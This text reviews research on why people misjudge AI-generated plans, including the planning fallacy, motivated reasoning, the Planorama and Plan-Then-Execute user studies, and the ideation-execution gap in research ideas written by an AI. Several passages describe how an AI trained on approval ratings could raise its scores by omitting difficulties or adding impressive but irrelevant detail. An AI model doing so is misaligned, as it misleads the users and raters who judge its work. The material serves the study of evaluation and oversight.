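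Their observers also had advantages that evaluators of AI plans often lack. They were students predicting when another student would finish an assignment, and they knew the deadline. The observers who saw only the student's thoughts and plans were a little less pessimistic (8.0 days) than those who saw the record of past assignments (8.8 days). That difference is small and statistically weak, but it points towards more optimism when people see a plan without a track record, as evaluators of AI plans usually do.

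Reminding planners of their track record has a limited effect. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues had some students recall how close to the deadline they usually finished, then describe how the tutorial might end up taking that long too. The exercise resembles the later method of reference class forecasting, which bases a prediction on the record of similar projects. It removed the average bias, as students predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0 on average. But the typical error was 1.9 days, about the same as the 1.8 days without the exercise, because some students were now too pessimistic while others were still too optimistic. Recalling past assignments without connecting them to the new one left students about as optimistic as before.

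This research also doesn't explain why people overestimate what a plan will achieve. The tutorial took an hour and nearly anyone could finish it, so the only uncertainty was when they would. The planning fallacy therefore helps explain why people accept plans that need more time or money than they have, but the night-baking plan could run on schedule and within budget and still cut the electricity bill by only 5%.

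### Large rewards in the distant future

An evaluator with an accurate forecast can also choose badly by giving it too little weight. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope tested this in 1998 by separating how desirable an outcome is from how feasible it is, meaning how easy it is to reach. Their paper *Temporal Construal* (2003) describes the experiments and the theory behind them.

In one study, students at Tel Aviv University chose assignments for a psychology course. The topics were either interesting, such as romantic love, or dull, such as the history of social psychology. The readings were either in Hebrew, the students' own language, or in English, which made them harder. Each student chose one assignment to start immediately and another to start nine weeks later, with a week to complete each. Students gave up interest for ease in the immediate assignment but did the reverse in the later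 one, although they would have no more time to do it.

Another experiment asked people how many hours they would spend on various activities, such as studying, paid work and watching television. They planned 67.5 hours for the following week and 81.5 hours for a week a year away. For the following week, people who planned more academic work planned less of everything else. For the distant week this trade-off disappeared, as though time spent on one activity left no less for the others. An evaluator who reads a year-long plan in this way could judge each step feasible and miss that the steps together need more time than is available.

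Trope and Liberman also describe experiments with gambles, which come closest to the choice between plans A and B. People bid for lotteries that they would play either that day or two months later. The lotteries came in sets with the same expected value, so a set might include a 90% chance of $6.67 and a 10% chance of $60. People bid most for the likely small prizes when they would play the same day, and most for the unlikely large ones when they would play two months later. In a related experiment, people always wanted to know the size of the prize but were much less interested in the odds when the prize was small.

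Giving too little weight to the odds can lead to the same choice as misjudging them. Let $B$ be a plan's benefit if it works, $q$ its real chance of working, and $w$ the weight that the evaluator gives to that chance:

$$J = B\,q^{w}$$

At $w = 1$ this is the correct value, and at $w = 0$ the evaluator looks only at the benefit. An evaluator who knows the real chances exactly (5% for plan A's benefit of 100, 80% for plan B's benefit of 30) values the plans as follows:

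| Weight on the chance | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.6 | 16.6 | 26.2 |
| 0.4 | 30.2 | 27.4 |
| 0.2 | 54.9 | 28.7 |

Below a weight of about 0.43, the evaluator prefers plan A without any false beliefs about it, so more accurate forecasts would not help. Trope and Liberman similarly argue that people seem to learn so little from their own overruns because finding out that projects are harder than expected hardly matters to someone who gives difficulty little weight.

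These results concern how easy a task is, whereas the feasibility that matters for an AI's plan is whether it can work at all. Every student could have done the English readings, and choosing an interesting topic over an easy one may be wise. The experiments show that people give less weight to difficulty when it is further in the future, but not that they adopt plans that cannot succeed.

The underlying theory has also fared badly in recent tests. It holds that people think about distant events more abstractly, in terms of why someone does a thing rather than how, and that this leads them to give desirability more weight. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim about abstraction with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. About a quarter of them took part in a repeat of an experiment from the 1998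 paper, in which people imagined doing something either tomorrow or next year and chose between an abstract and a concrete description of it. "Locking a door", for example, could be "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". The difference between the tomorrow and next-year groups was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment, which is a large effect.

Calderon and colleagues did not repeat the experiments in which people chose between desirable and feasible options, so their results could still be sound even if the explanation for them is wrong. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future*, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1998 paper. But Calderon and colleagues also found that most earlier experiments on the theory were far too small to detect an effect of the size they measured,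 which is a reason to treat the choice experiments with caution.

*Desirability or Feasibility* (2012) proposes that people who decide for others focus more on desirability than people who decide for themselves. *The impact of desirability and feasibility considerations for self and others* reports this pattern in four studies, both when people predicted others' preferences and when they chose on others' behalf. If the pattern holds, it matters a great deal for hired evaluators. An evaluator with no part in a plan might expect delays, as the observers of the computer tutorial did, and still approve it because the delays will affect someone else. However, both papers derive their prediction from the theory about abstraction, and Calderon and colleagues found no support for that theory when they compared close with distant people.

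### Wanting a plan to work

People who badly want a problem solved have a reason to believe in any plan that promises to solve it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence on how such wishes affect beliefs. She concluded that people look for an argument for the conclusion they want that would convince a neutral observer, and give up that conclusion if they cannot find one. The wish affects which memories they search, which rules of inference they apply and which evidence they look for. People whose main goal is accuracy think harder and consider more alternatives.

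According to Kunda, people can engage in wishful thinking only as far as they can find good arguments for what they want to believe. An AI that writes a plan removes much of this limit because it also supplies the arguments. For example, an evaluator who hopes that night baking will save a bakery no longer needs to invent a reason to believe it if the plan already gives one.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez, in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), showed that what people wish were true can change how much they check. Students tested their saliva with a paper strip, supposedly for an enzyme deficiency linked to later disease. The strip was ordinary yellow paper that never changed colour. Some students believed that a colour change would reveal the deficiency, so the unchanged strip was good news. Others believed that a change would show they were healthy, so the same strip was bad news. Students who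 got bad news waited longer before accepting the result, were more likely to test the strip again, and afterwards tended to rate the test as less accurate.

The people who got good news did nothing obviously unreasonable. They watched the strip, saw the expected result and stopped. Evaluators may go wrong in the same way if they read a welcome plan once and an unwelcome one twice. Checking every plan the same amount would remove this difference but would not improve the checks.

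An informal exercise shows what wishful thinking about plans can look like. The organiser of a planning workshop gave three young researchers in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn how things behave by moving around, but these researchers had to write down a complete plan, give each step a probability and try to solve the level on the first attempt.

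In separate sessions, each of the three studied the level and decided that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true and carried out the plan, which failed. Each then found another assumption, which seemed likely only because the level looked unsolvable without it, and gave that one about 70% too. After three attempts each, they had made nine predictions, eight at roughly 70% and one at 60%, and all nine were wrong. If the stated chances had been right and the attempts independent, all nine would fail about once in 38,000 tries.

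This evidence is weak. The exercise had three participants and no comparison group, the attempts were not independent, and the only account comes from the organiser, who admits to having thought immediately of a familiar complaint about over-optimistic plans for AI safety. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One participant solved a level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given the plan a suitably low chance of working. The puzzle may also have encouraged the error, because the level was designed to have a solution. If every other route really is closed, the remaining assumption must be true, however odd it looks. One reader of the account pointed out that the participants were wrong to think they had ruled out the other routes. Another reader, an experienced player, put the success rate of such last-resort guesses below 10%.

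The same reasoning is worse outside a game, where nobody guarantees that a solution exists. An evaluator who has asked an AI for help with a serious problem and received one plan may also think that it has to work because nothing else will, and so judge its weakest step too generously. The exercise doesn't test this, since all its participants wrote their own plans.

### Knowing too little to object

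Evaluators with no stake in a plan and no special hopes for it can still overrate it because they don't notice how little of it they understand. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip, a cylinder lock and a flush toilet. The students then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they had to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock.

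Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was strong for devices and natural phenomena, weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, and weak or absent for the plots of films and for procedures such as baking biscuits. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that the illusion arises partly because people know what the parts of a device are called and what each part is for, and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They also suggest that people seldom have to explain a mechanism aloud, so they rarely find out that they can't.

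A plan is partly a procedure and partly like a device. Its steps are the procedure, and people are fairly good at judging whether they understand them. They can tell, for example, whether they know how to move the baking to the night. The way the steps achieve the goal is a mechanism, like the inside of the lock. An evaluator who understands every step of the night-baking plan can easily feel that they also understand why it would halve the bill. Asking them to work out where the electricity goes, hour by hour, would quickly show whether they do.

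Technical language can strengthen people's feeling that they have understood something. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings and asked them to rate an explanation of each. For example, people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they have trouble setting aside their own point of view, while a bad one merely restated the finding by saying that people misjudge what others know. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the argument.

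People with no training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad ones, and they rated the bad ones clearly below the midpoint of the scale. Adding irrelevant detail about brain scans raised their ratings of the bad explanations to slightly above the midpoint, but barely changed their ratings of the good ones. The detail also swayed students taking a first course in cognitive neuroscience, even at the end of the course. It didn't improve experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

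For approval reward, this error is more worrying than general optimism because an AI can learn to add such detail to weak plans. Wen and colleagues' question-answering models similarly learned to support wrong answers with dubious evidence. The experts' results are encouraging, but those experts were rating explanations in their own field, and the ideal explanation already existed. An expert judging a new plan may recognise padding without knowing whether the plan will work.

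### Evidence that evaluators are too cautious

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues, found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals, which suggests that people don't simply love ambitious ideas. The experiment took place inside a real grant competition at a leading medical school, where 142 researchers each scored 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers were assigned proposals at random and did not know who had written them. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting how many of a proposal's pairs of keywords had never appeared together in the published literature.

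In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, expert reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They were also harder on proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. The experiment did not compare scores with how the research turned out, so we can't tell whether the reviewers were unfair to novel ideas or right to expect more of them to fail.

People can also be cautious when choosing among their own ideas. In *The Selection of Creative Ideas after Individual Idea Generation* (2010), Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe had people think of ideas and then select the best. The participants tended to choose feasible and desirable ideas over original ones. Instructions to select creative ideas made their choices more original but left them less satisfied with those choices.

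These results fit Silver and Sutton's complaint that human judges hold an AI back by failing to appreciate unfamiliar strategies. They don't necessarily conflict with the worry that people reward appealing plans that don't work, because an appealing plan need not be novel. Rietzschel and colleagues found that people wanted ideas to be desirable as well as feasible, and a plan can promise a very desirable result by familiar means.

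A penalty for novelty can even help an overrated plan win if it sounds ordinary. Suppose selling the refrigerators' waste heat to the flats above the bakery would cut the bill by 30%, but a cautious evaluator lowers the estimate to 15% because the plan is unusual. The same evaluator estimates that night baking, which sounds ordinary, would save 50%. They would still rank night baking first if they had overrated it by only a quarter as much. Caution about unfamiliar plans lowers the average score, but not the scores of familiar plans that fail for reasons the evaluator has missed.

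### When appeal beats feasibility

Whether evaluators favour appeal or feasibility seems to depend largely on whether they can see the difficulty. The students in Tel Aviv could see which readings were in English, and the grant reviewers could recognise an unfamiliar method. In such cases people consider feasibility, and often give it a lot of weight, particularly when they will soon face the difficulty themselves. An evaluator who knows that the grant has closed or that the machine doesn't exist is fairly likely to resist a plan that depends on it.

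People are most likely to overrate an appealing plan when every step looks possible and the flaw is in how the steps lead to the goal. Evaluators then have to notice that they don't understand a mechanism, and Rozenblit and Keil found that people are bad at this. Readers without expertise may take technical detail as a sign of careful thought. If they also want the plan to work, they have less reason to keep looking for the flaw. If the results are years away, they are unlikely to learn from the mistake before they rate the next plan.

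Which of these causes apply depends on who the evaluator is. A paid rater with no stake in the outcome is less prone to wishful thinking and may expect more delays than the planner, but often lacks the knowledge to judge whether the plan would work. The user who asked for the plan may know the bakery far better but also want the plan to succeed. A specialist is harder to impress with jargon and finds faults more quickly, at least within their own field. Instructions also matter. Guidelines that ask raters to reward creative or ambitious plans would probably make them give less weight to feasibility, as the instruction to choose creative ideas did in Rietzschel and colleagues' experiments.

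If evaluators like large benefits and mark down every difficulty they notice, the plans that score best will promise a large benefit and have no noticeable difficulty. An AI trained on these ratings can score well by finding better plans or by leaving out difficulties, such as the fact that a landlord may refuse permission. Even evaluators who care a great deal about feasibility would reward both, and the AI's plans would not necessarily look bolder.

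## Do users prefer the AI plans that help them succeed?

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people's preferences barely predicted which AI plans helped them. They built Planorama, a website where 126 people answered maths and trivia questions with the help of plans written by language models. They recorded what people thought of a plan before trying it and then how well it worked, both of which are needed to test whether people overrate AI plans.

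The 150 maths and 150 trivia questions each took several steps to answer. One asked for the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces began. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had got all 300 wrong without a plan. Balepur and colleagues had four language models write two plans for each question. The plans typically had about three steps and guided the user without giving away the answer.

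In each round, a user read a question and both plans, then picked the plan they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The website then gave them one of the plans at random, regardless of their choice. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia, and had three minutes to answer. Balepur and colleagues recorded whether the first answer was right and how long the user took. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

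The experiment randomly assigned which plan each user followed. If users had always followed the plan they picked, the experiment couldn't have shown how well the other plan worked.

### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because after the first attempt they would know the answer. Each plan therefore had its own group of users, seven to nine on average, and one group might have been better at maths by chance.

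Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test item together. Here an item is a question combined with one of its plans. The chance that a user with skill $\theta$ answers correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\theta - \beta)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and $\gamma$ is how strongly skill affects the result. The question is the same for both plans, so the plan with the lower $\beta$ is the more helpful one.

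Suppose, with invented figures and $\gamma = 1$, that plan A has a difficulty of 0.5 and plan B a difficulty of −0.5. Users with a skill of 1.5 try plan A, and 73% of them succeed. Users with a skill of 0 try plan B, and 62% succeed. Plan A has the higher success rate only because its users are more skilled, and 88% of them would have succeeded with plan B. The model can adjust for skill because the same people also answer many other questions.

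The model also uses the same difficulty to predict the logarithm of the time a user takes, which rises with difficulty and falls with skill. It uses only the times of users who answered correctly, since someone who takes a long time to fail may be confused by the plan or just persistent.

### How often preferences matched help

Balepur and colleagues checked whether the plan most users preferred in each pair was the more helpful one. They also tested substitutes for human preference: GPT-4o as a judge, six reward models (trained to predict people's ratings), and an AI agent based on GPT-4o that carried out the plans itself. Random guessing would pick the more helpful plan half the time.

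| How the plan was chosen | Maths: picked the more helpful plan | Trivia: picked the more helpful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by most users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Preferred by GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Preferred by a reward model (range of six) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Worked better for the AI agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

These figures imply that most users preferred the more helpful plan for 152 questions and the less helpful one for 129, with 19 ties. If ties count as half, the more helpful plan was preferred for 54% of the questions, a result that coin tosses could easily produce over 300 pairs.

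Some of the disagreement must come from error in measuring which plan was more helpful. Suppose one plan really leads 85% of users to the right answer and the other 75%. With nine users on each, the better plan would come out ahead only about 70% of the time, counting ties as half, so even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong in about 30% of such pairs. Balepur and colleagues show that the better plan in each pair clearly beat the worse one, but they used the same results to decide which plan was better, which would produce a gap even between identical plans. Still, the measurements reflect some real differences between plans, because the AI agent's results in trivia agreed with them more often than chance would explain.

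Another of their tests avoids this problem because it doesn't require deciding which plan was better. It compared people who happened to receive the plan they had picked with people who received the other one. The two groups hardly differed in accuracy or speed. This also rules out the possibility that people choose well for themselves and only disagree about what helps.

Users' preferences did partly reflect speed. Balepur and colleagues found that users preferred the more helpful maths plan 61% of the time when helpfulness meant speed alone, and 50% of the time when it meant accuracy. Users may have been able to see which plan involved less work, but not which would lead to the right answer.

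A judge this weak gets little out of choosing among many plans. If judged and true values follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance of ranking two plans correctly is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A success rate of 54% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. In the earlier model of plan selection, where merit and error varied equally, the correlation was 0.71 and the best-rated of 10 plans had a true value of 1.09. With a correlation of 0.12, the best-rated plan has a true value of 0.18. Allowing for as much measurement error as in the example above would raise this value to about 0.3.

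### What the preferences responded to

To find out what makes users prefer a plan, Balepur and colleagues looked at five simple features: the number of steps, the number of words per step, how many words the plan shared with the question, the variety of its vocabulary and how easy it was to read.

Users preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps in both maths and trivia. In trivia, they also preferred plans that repeated more words from the question. Neither feature predicted which maths plans helped. In trivia, repeating the question didn't predict helpfulness either, but shorter plans were somewhat more helpful, so the preference for them was partly justified. Trivia plans that were harder to read also helped slightly more, perhaps because they were more specific.

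The five features together explained only 12% of the variation in users' preferences for maths plans and 14% for trivia plans. They explained far more of the variation in the preferences of the AI judges (GPT-4o and the reward models combined), with 37% for maths and 58% for trivia. They explained 0% of the variation in how much maths plans helped users and 5% for trivia plans. An AI trained on scores from such a judge could therefore raise its score considerably by changing the wording of its plans, with little or no benefit to users.

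In trivia, all six reward models matched users' preferences (60–66%) better than they matched what helped users (51–53%), as one would expect if the models had learned what people like. The maths results are less clear, since only two of the six matched users' preferences better than what helped them. The reward models were worst at choosing plans for the AI agent. In both subjects, they scored the less effective plan higher in more than half of the pairs.

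### When users preferred the less helpful plan

Balepur and colleagues read through the 129 pairs in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan, and found several recurring patterns.

Some plans had flaws that became clear only when people tried them. For the Auckland Aces question, users preferred a plan that looked for the country in a single search. When one user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page about the Super Smash tournament. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

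Other plans had appealing wording. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan told users to find his "major films" and another told them to find his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second wording, but five of them typed that phrase into the search tool and landed on the page for *John Carter*, a famous flop. Only 67% of users succeeded with the second plan, compared with 100% with the first.

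Users also seemed to prefer familiar methods. In one maths question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-pointers in each. Users have to find her average number of three-pointers per game. Most preferred the plan that worked out the season's total points from three-pointers and then divided by the number of games. The other plan divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracted the 14 points from free throws and two-pointers. That leaves 9 points, or three three-pointers. Everyone who used this plan got the right answer, compared with 30% of those who used the familiar method.

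These explanations are guesses made after the fact, since users did not say why they chose the plans they did. It is also easy to find a plausible flaw in each case when looking only at cases where preferences went wrong. But the Auckland Aces and Andrew Stanton examples show how a small choice of words can cause trouble that is hard to foresee.

Very few of the plans were infeasible. Balepur and colleagues checked them by hand before the experiment, and users with a plan generally did better than those who chose to write their own. The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by users and the AI agent, drawn from the least helpful plans. Most failed because the user or agent carried out a correct step badly. For example, one plan told users to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica", and someone counted six letters instead of seven.

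Planorama therefore shows that people misjudge how useful workable plans are, not that they fall for unworkable ones. Its tasks were also short and had known answers, and the models that wrote the plans date from 2024 or earlier. A business plan takes longer to carry out and gives its user more chances to notice a problem and change course, but its evaluator must predict much more.

### Trusting a plan that will fail

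*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice when a plan is flawed. The researchers recruited 347 people online to use an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, for six simulated everyday tasks. They analysed results from 248 of them, after excluding four outliers and people who failed attention checks. The assistant wrote a plan with numbered main steps, then turned each one into a single action, such as booking a flight. Three of the six plans had flaws.

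He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups, with 60 to 64 people in each after the exclusions. One group could edit the plans, another could correct the assistant's actions as it carried them out, a third could do both and the last could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. The group with no control shows most clearly how people judged the original plans:

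| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of this group trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one. He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the flawed plans looked, since they were neatly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

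The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both trades under one main step. The assistant could take only one action per main step, so it made the first trade and never got to the second. The plan always failed unless someone split the step in two, yet 89% of people trusted it. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit, so they could have spotted the problem, but a human assistant given the same plan would have made both trades.

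The other flawed plans are weaker evidence. The credit card plan left out a step to look up the full card number, but it still led to the correct result 78% of the time. Trusting it was therefore reasonable, yet He and colleagues counted everyone who did as mistaken. The repair plan's last step was to notify the user, which none of the assistant's available actions could do.

For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even a careful reader of the plan couldn't have caught this mistake, because it came later.

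### Does more control help?

He and colleagues expected that people who could edit a plan would read it more critically and judge it better. Of the 121 participants with this option, 104 edited at least one plan, but their trust was no better matched to the quality of the plans. In all four groups, about half of the judgements were right by the researchers' standard.

Editing fixed some flawed plans but made some correct ones worse. When users could edit the plan, the success rate for the currency task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, so a few people found the flaw. In the groups whose assistant acted without supervision, editing lowered the success rate for the alarm task from 95% to 75%. Overall, people with control over both stages found the work more demanding than those with no control, and got the right result about as often (56% versus 54% of the time).

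Correcting the assistant's actions helped most when the error became visible only as the assistant acted. Among people who could not edit the plans, it raised the success rate for the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%. Most people did not notice that the itinerary was wrong, even when they could have changed it.

Participants who reported more experience with language models trusted the assistant more, but were no better at telling flawed plans from correct ones. This result concerns general experience with AI rather than knowledge of banking or repairs, so it doesn't show how well a specialist would have judged the plans.

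### Plans that readers can check

People did better at spotting bad plans in a small experiment where they could check every step against fixed rules. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. Some plans came from Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that searches through possible actions. Its plans for these problems were always correct. Others came from GPT-4o, and half of those were wrong. A wrong plan might have the robot leave a room it wasn't in or end with a ball in the wrong place.

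Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners: Fast Downward (a conventional planning program), GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with an explanation, and GPT-4o with a chance to refine the plan. They made the right decision on 88% of Fast Downward's plans, all of which they should have accepted, and on 76% of the plans from GPT-4o alone. Before learning whether a plan was correct, they also trusted Fast Downward more, rating it 5.7 on a 7-point scale compared with 4.0 for GPT-4o.

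This fits the idea that people can often catch an infeasible plan when they can see what would make it fail. The puzzle showed them everything they needed: where the robot was, which balls it held and where each ball had to go. But most real plans depend on facts that evaluators aren't shown.

Explanations appeared to help, raising the share of correct decisions from 76% to 88%. But the researchers wrote them by hand and began each one by saying whether the plan was right, so participants had seen the answer before they decided. An AI's explanation of its own plan might be wrong.

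For the refinable plans, participants chose one of two steps, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. The new version could still be wrong. Average trust was higher than with GPT-4o alone (4.45 versus 3.85), but participants made the correct decision less often (69% versus 76%). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been fixed and check it less carefully. If so, letting evaluators ask for changes could make them more likely to approve a plan without making the plan better.

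However, neither difference was statistically significant, and the two groups rated their trust after different feedback. People who used GPT-4o alone learned whether the plan was right before giving their final trust rating, and half the time it was wrong. People who refined a plan weren't told whether the new version was right, which might be the only reason their trust was higher.

### Newer systems

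No one seems to have directly replicated Planorama or *Plan-Then-Execute* with models from 2026. A repeat of Planorama would need harder questions, since current models could probably answer most of the original ones without a user's help. Better models also make fewer obvious mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier for people to find.

Related work suggests that people check an AI's work less as they become more comfortable with it. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people planned and carried out tasks with language models. Before they started, they rated their trust in language models in general at an average of 3.6 out of 7. They rated their trust in the system they used at 5.5. These ratings concern different things, so they don't show how much trust grew during the session. People checked intermediate results early in the session but checked less in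 the second half, when they were tired and in a hurry to finish. This decline matters more for paid evaluators, who may rate plans for hours.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an AI agent that uses a web browser, where they could see both its plan and its actions. In an initial study with 12 employees of a large technology company, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could edit the plan and step in while the agent worked.

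The researchers then tried different ways of presenting the agent's work to another 12 people. People found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and a well-written plan also presents its reader with a reasonable process.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 more people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their overall accuracy was about the same, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

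## Can experts tell which AI research ideas will hold up in practice?

Researchers who review proposals in their own field ought to judge plans better than people following a trivia plan, because they know what others have tried and reviewing is part of their job. A Stanford University group tested such researchers in two linked studies. In the first, researchers rated written ideas, some by people and some by an AI. In the second, other researchers spent months carrying out 43 of those ideas, and reviewers rated the results.

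### What reviewers thought of the ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, to write ideas or rate them on paper. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both. Every idea proposed a new way of prompting language models (wording or arranging their instructions) to improve them in one of seven areas, such as maths, coding or social bias. The writers filled in a template that asked for a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback, so each idea was also a plan.

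The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each topic, the system looked up related papers and wrote 4,000 ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs. The reviewers saw 49 of its top picks and 49 that Chenglei Si chose by hand from the same output (17 ideas were in both sets). A language model rewrote every idea in the same style to hide who had written it.

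| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas, system's picks | AI ideas, Si's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, and this difference held up in every statistical test Si and colleagues tried. They also rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The human ideas were not their writers' best work. Most writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their ideas in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

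Feasibility hardly affected the reviewers' overall scores. The overall score correlated 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty and 0.64 with expected effectiveness, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Feasibility scores varied at least as much as the others, so the low correlation isn't because the ideas all seemed equally feasible. If developers trained an AI on these overall scores, the training would put very little pressure on it to write feasible plans.

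The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked how often the halves agreed on whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter. They agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 72% for papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, where reviewers can see results.

### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

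Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each researcher named their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

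| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Si and colleagues call the change in an idea's scores between proposal and finished project the ideation-execution gap. AI ideas lost 1.88 points for effectiveness, compared with 0.05 for human ideas. The overall scores fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ideas. On the reviewers' scale for finished projects, an effectiveness score of 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods in some tests, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means the new method mostly did no better than existing ones. The average AI idea therefore went from looking promising to producing results somewhere between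 mixed and ineffective.

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, chance could explain all of those final differences. The human ideas are significantly ahead on most scores if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. So the study gives good evidence that the AI ideas looked better than they were, and much weaker evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

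Differences in how people carried out the ideas might account for some of this. They spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. However, reviewers gave both groups' code the same average score and thought both had followed the original ideas about equally closely. Another 23 people signed up but didn't finish. Si and colleagues attribute all but one of these dropouts to personal reasons, but some people may have found it easier to quit when their idea looked unpromising.

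### What the reviewers had missed

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict", but said the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. This resembles the way of valuing plan A that gives too little weight to the odds, since the reviewer scored what the idea would be worth if it worked without judging how likely that was. After the experiments, almost all reviewers considered how well the method had worked. For example, one found that an AI-generated idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks hardly improved on simply prompting the model to show empathy.

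Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed problems that they could have found in the proposals. Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by topic and found that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy use of computing power and the question of whether a method would work elsewhere. Reading a finished paper seems to prompt reviewers to raise these issues. Reviewers also spent an average of 53 minutes on a paper, compared with 32 minutes on a proposal.

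The AI ideas also lost about a point for novelty, which is harder to explain because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original. Reviewers may have found more earlier work along the same lines, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else about a project. In the second case, some of the fall in the other scores may also reflect general disappointment.

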